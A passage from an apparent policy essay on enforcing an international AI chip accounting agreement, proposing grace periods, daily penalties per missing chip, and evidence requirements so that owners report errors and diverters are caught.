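At Dounreay, the European Commission took into account that the operator itself had reported the gap and stopped the plant. A chip agreement could go further and impose no penalty for an error that an owner corrects before inspectors find it, or within ten days of a closing. Without this exemption, owners would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

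After that, the charge should exceed what the missing chips could earn. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, it earns $48 a day. At a charge of $100 per chip per day, an owner who explained 15 missing chips 20 days late would owe $30,000, about the price of one H100. That would encourage a careless company to keep better records, but only the deadline and the inspection could deter a government that wanted the chips for a prohibited training run.

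Letters and meetings should not extend the deadline. Only an owner that has already opened its storerooms should get extra time, and only for delays that inspectors or another company cause.

A correction should also require evidence. An owner who reports a clerical error should have to produce the chip, the next holder's receipt or a certificate of destruction, because a diverter could otherwise use the grace period to invent an explanation. Inspectors should record even the corrections they accept, because a site that repeatedly finds its missing chips late in the grace period may be borrowing them from somewhere else.
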